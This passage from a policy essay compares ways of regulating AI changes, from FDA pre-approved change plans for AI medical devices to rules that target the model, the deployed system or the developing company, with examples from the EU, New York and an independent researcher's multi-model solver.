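A regulator would be overwhelmed if it reassessed a product after every change, but would lose track of the product if it never did. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a middle course for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, federal law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a plan of future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

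The plan describes each intended change, how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and what benefits and risks it may bring. For example, a company that sells software for finding tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would state which images the company will use for testing and how many tumours the new version must find. If the new version falls short, the company can't release it under the plan. The company would have to apply again before the software could start recommending treatment.

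Some rules and proposals make allowance for changes specified in advance. Under the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let its technical body approve a set of small changes to a training procedure before the run begins.

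For a general-purpose model, a plan might let the provider raise the token budget to 50 million, add tools from a list and fine-tune with up to a stated amount of compute. After each change, the provider would repeat an agreed set of dangerous-capability tests in the strongest scaffold available. A score above the agreed level, or a training method the plan did not mention, would require a new assessment. DeepSeek's reasoning training would have fallen outside any plan written in early 2024, so it would have required a new assessment, as a regulator would want.

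The tests are the hardest part, because a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose, unlike software that finds tumours. Doctors can check that software's answers, and a missed tumour is a much more direct measure of a device's failure than a biology benchmark score is of a model's danger. The tests would also have to cover combinations of permitted changes, since a larger budget and a new tool might each be harmless alone but not together. A plan that allowed something as minor-looking as "improvements to how the scaffold stores history" could have allowed much of the change in harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score so sharply.

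A plan also binds only the company that signed it. The maker of a medical device controls its updates, whereas many of the changes to a language model come from customers. A provider that hosts its model could pass the plan's limits on to customers, for instance by capping budgets and checking which tools they connect, but it can't do this once it releases the weights. Finally, someone independent would have to approve the plan, inspect the results and suspend the product if necessary. The FDA has long had that authority over devices, but no American agency has it over general-purpose models. In the EU, the AI Office could perhaps take on the role.

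### Regulating the model, the system or the company

A rule can apply to a model, to the system that people use or to the company behind it.

| Rule applies to | What it catches | What it misses | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Large training runs and substantial further training | New tools and scaffolds, longer computation, small fine-tunes and combinations of models | The AI Office, or inspectors who monitor chips |
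| Deployed system | The abilities people can actually use, from whatever source | Private systems that nobody declares, and changes between tests | Product regulators, with help from the companies that host models |
| Company | Everything a large developer does, including unreleased systems used by its own staff | Individuals, small companies and anyone using released weights | A national regulator or a state attorney general |

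New York has moved towards regulating companies. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state now uses revenue instead of compute to identify the large developers that have additional duties. A revenue test is easy to check and doesn't become outdated when training methods improve. It also makes sense if most dangerous systems will come from a few rich companies, since one set of duties can then cover their models, scaffolds and internal experiments.

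Such a rule would not cover the system that Land, an independent researcher, built from OpenAI's and Google's models to solve coloured puzzles. A limit on training compute would not cover it either, because Land did not train a model. This system is harmless, but a similar one built for hacking might not be, and only a rule for deployed systems would cover it.

The usual objection to regulating deployed systems is that it would affect a great many ordinary developers. A shop that connects a chatbot to its stock list, for example, has built a new system. If every such system needed an assessment, even a few thousand dollars in computation would stop many hobbyists, and the shop would learn nothing useful. The Commission had the same worry about fine-tuning, so it set the one-third threshold high enough that most developers could build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties.

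Supporters of system-level rules can reply that a rule needn't treat all systems alike. The host of a model could assess it with strong tools, a good scaffold and a large budget, then publish the conditions under which that assessment holds. Developers who stayed within those conditions would have no further duties. Anyone who wanted to connect the model to laboratory equipment, or to run thousands of attempts to break into networks, would need a separate assessment. This would spare the shop an assessment of its own while covering the systems most likely to be dangerous, and the AI Office would deal with a few hosts instead of their many customers.

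The reply is convincing for most hosted models, although it would require hosts to look more closely at what their customers are doing, which many businesses would resist. It is less convincing when a system uses several hosts. OpenAI and Google would each have seen only part of Land's solver, and neither could have assessed the whole. If a model's weights have been released, there may be no host, and a regulator would have to find the system before applying any rule to it.
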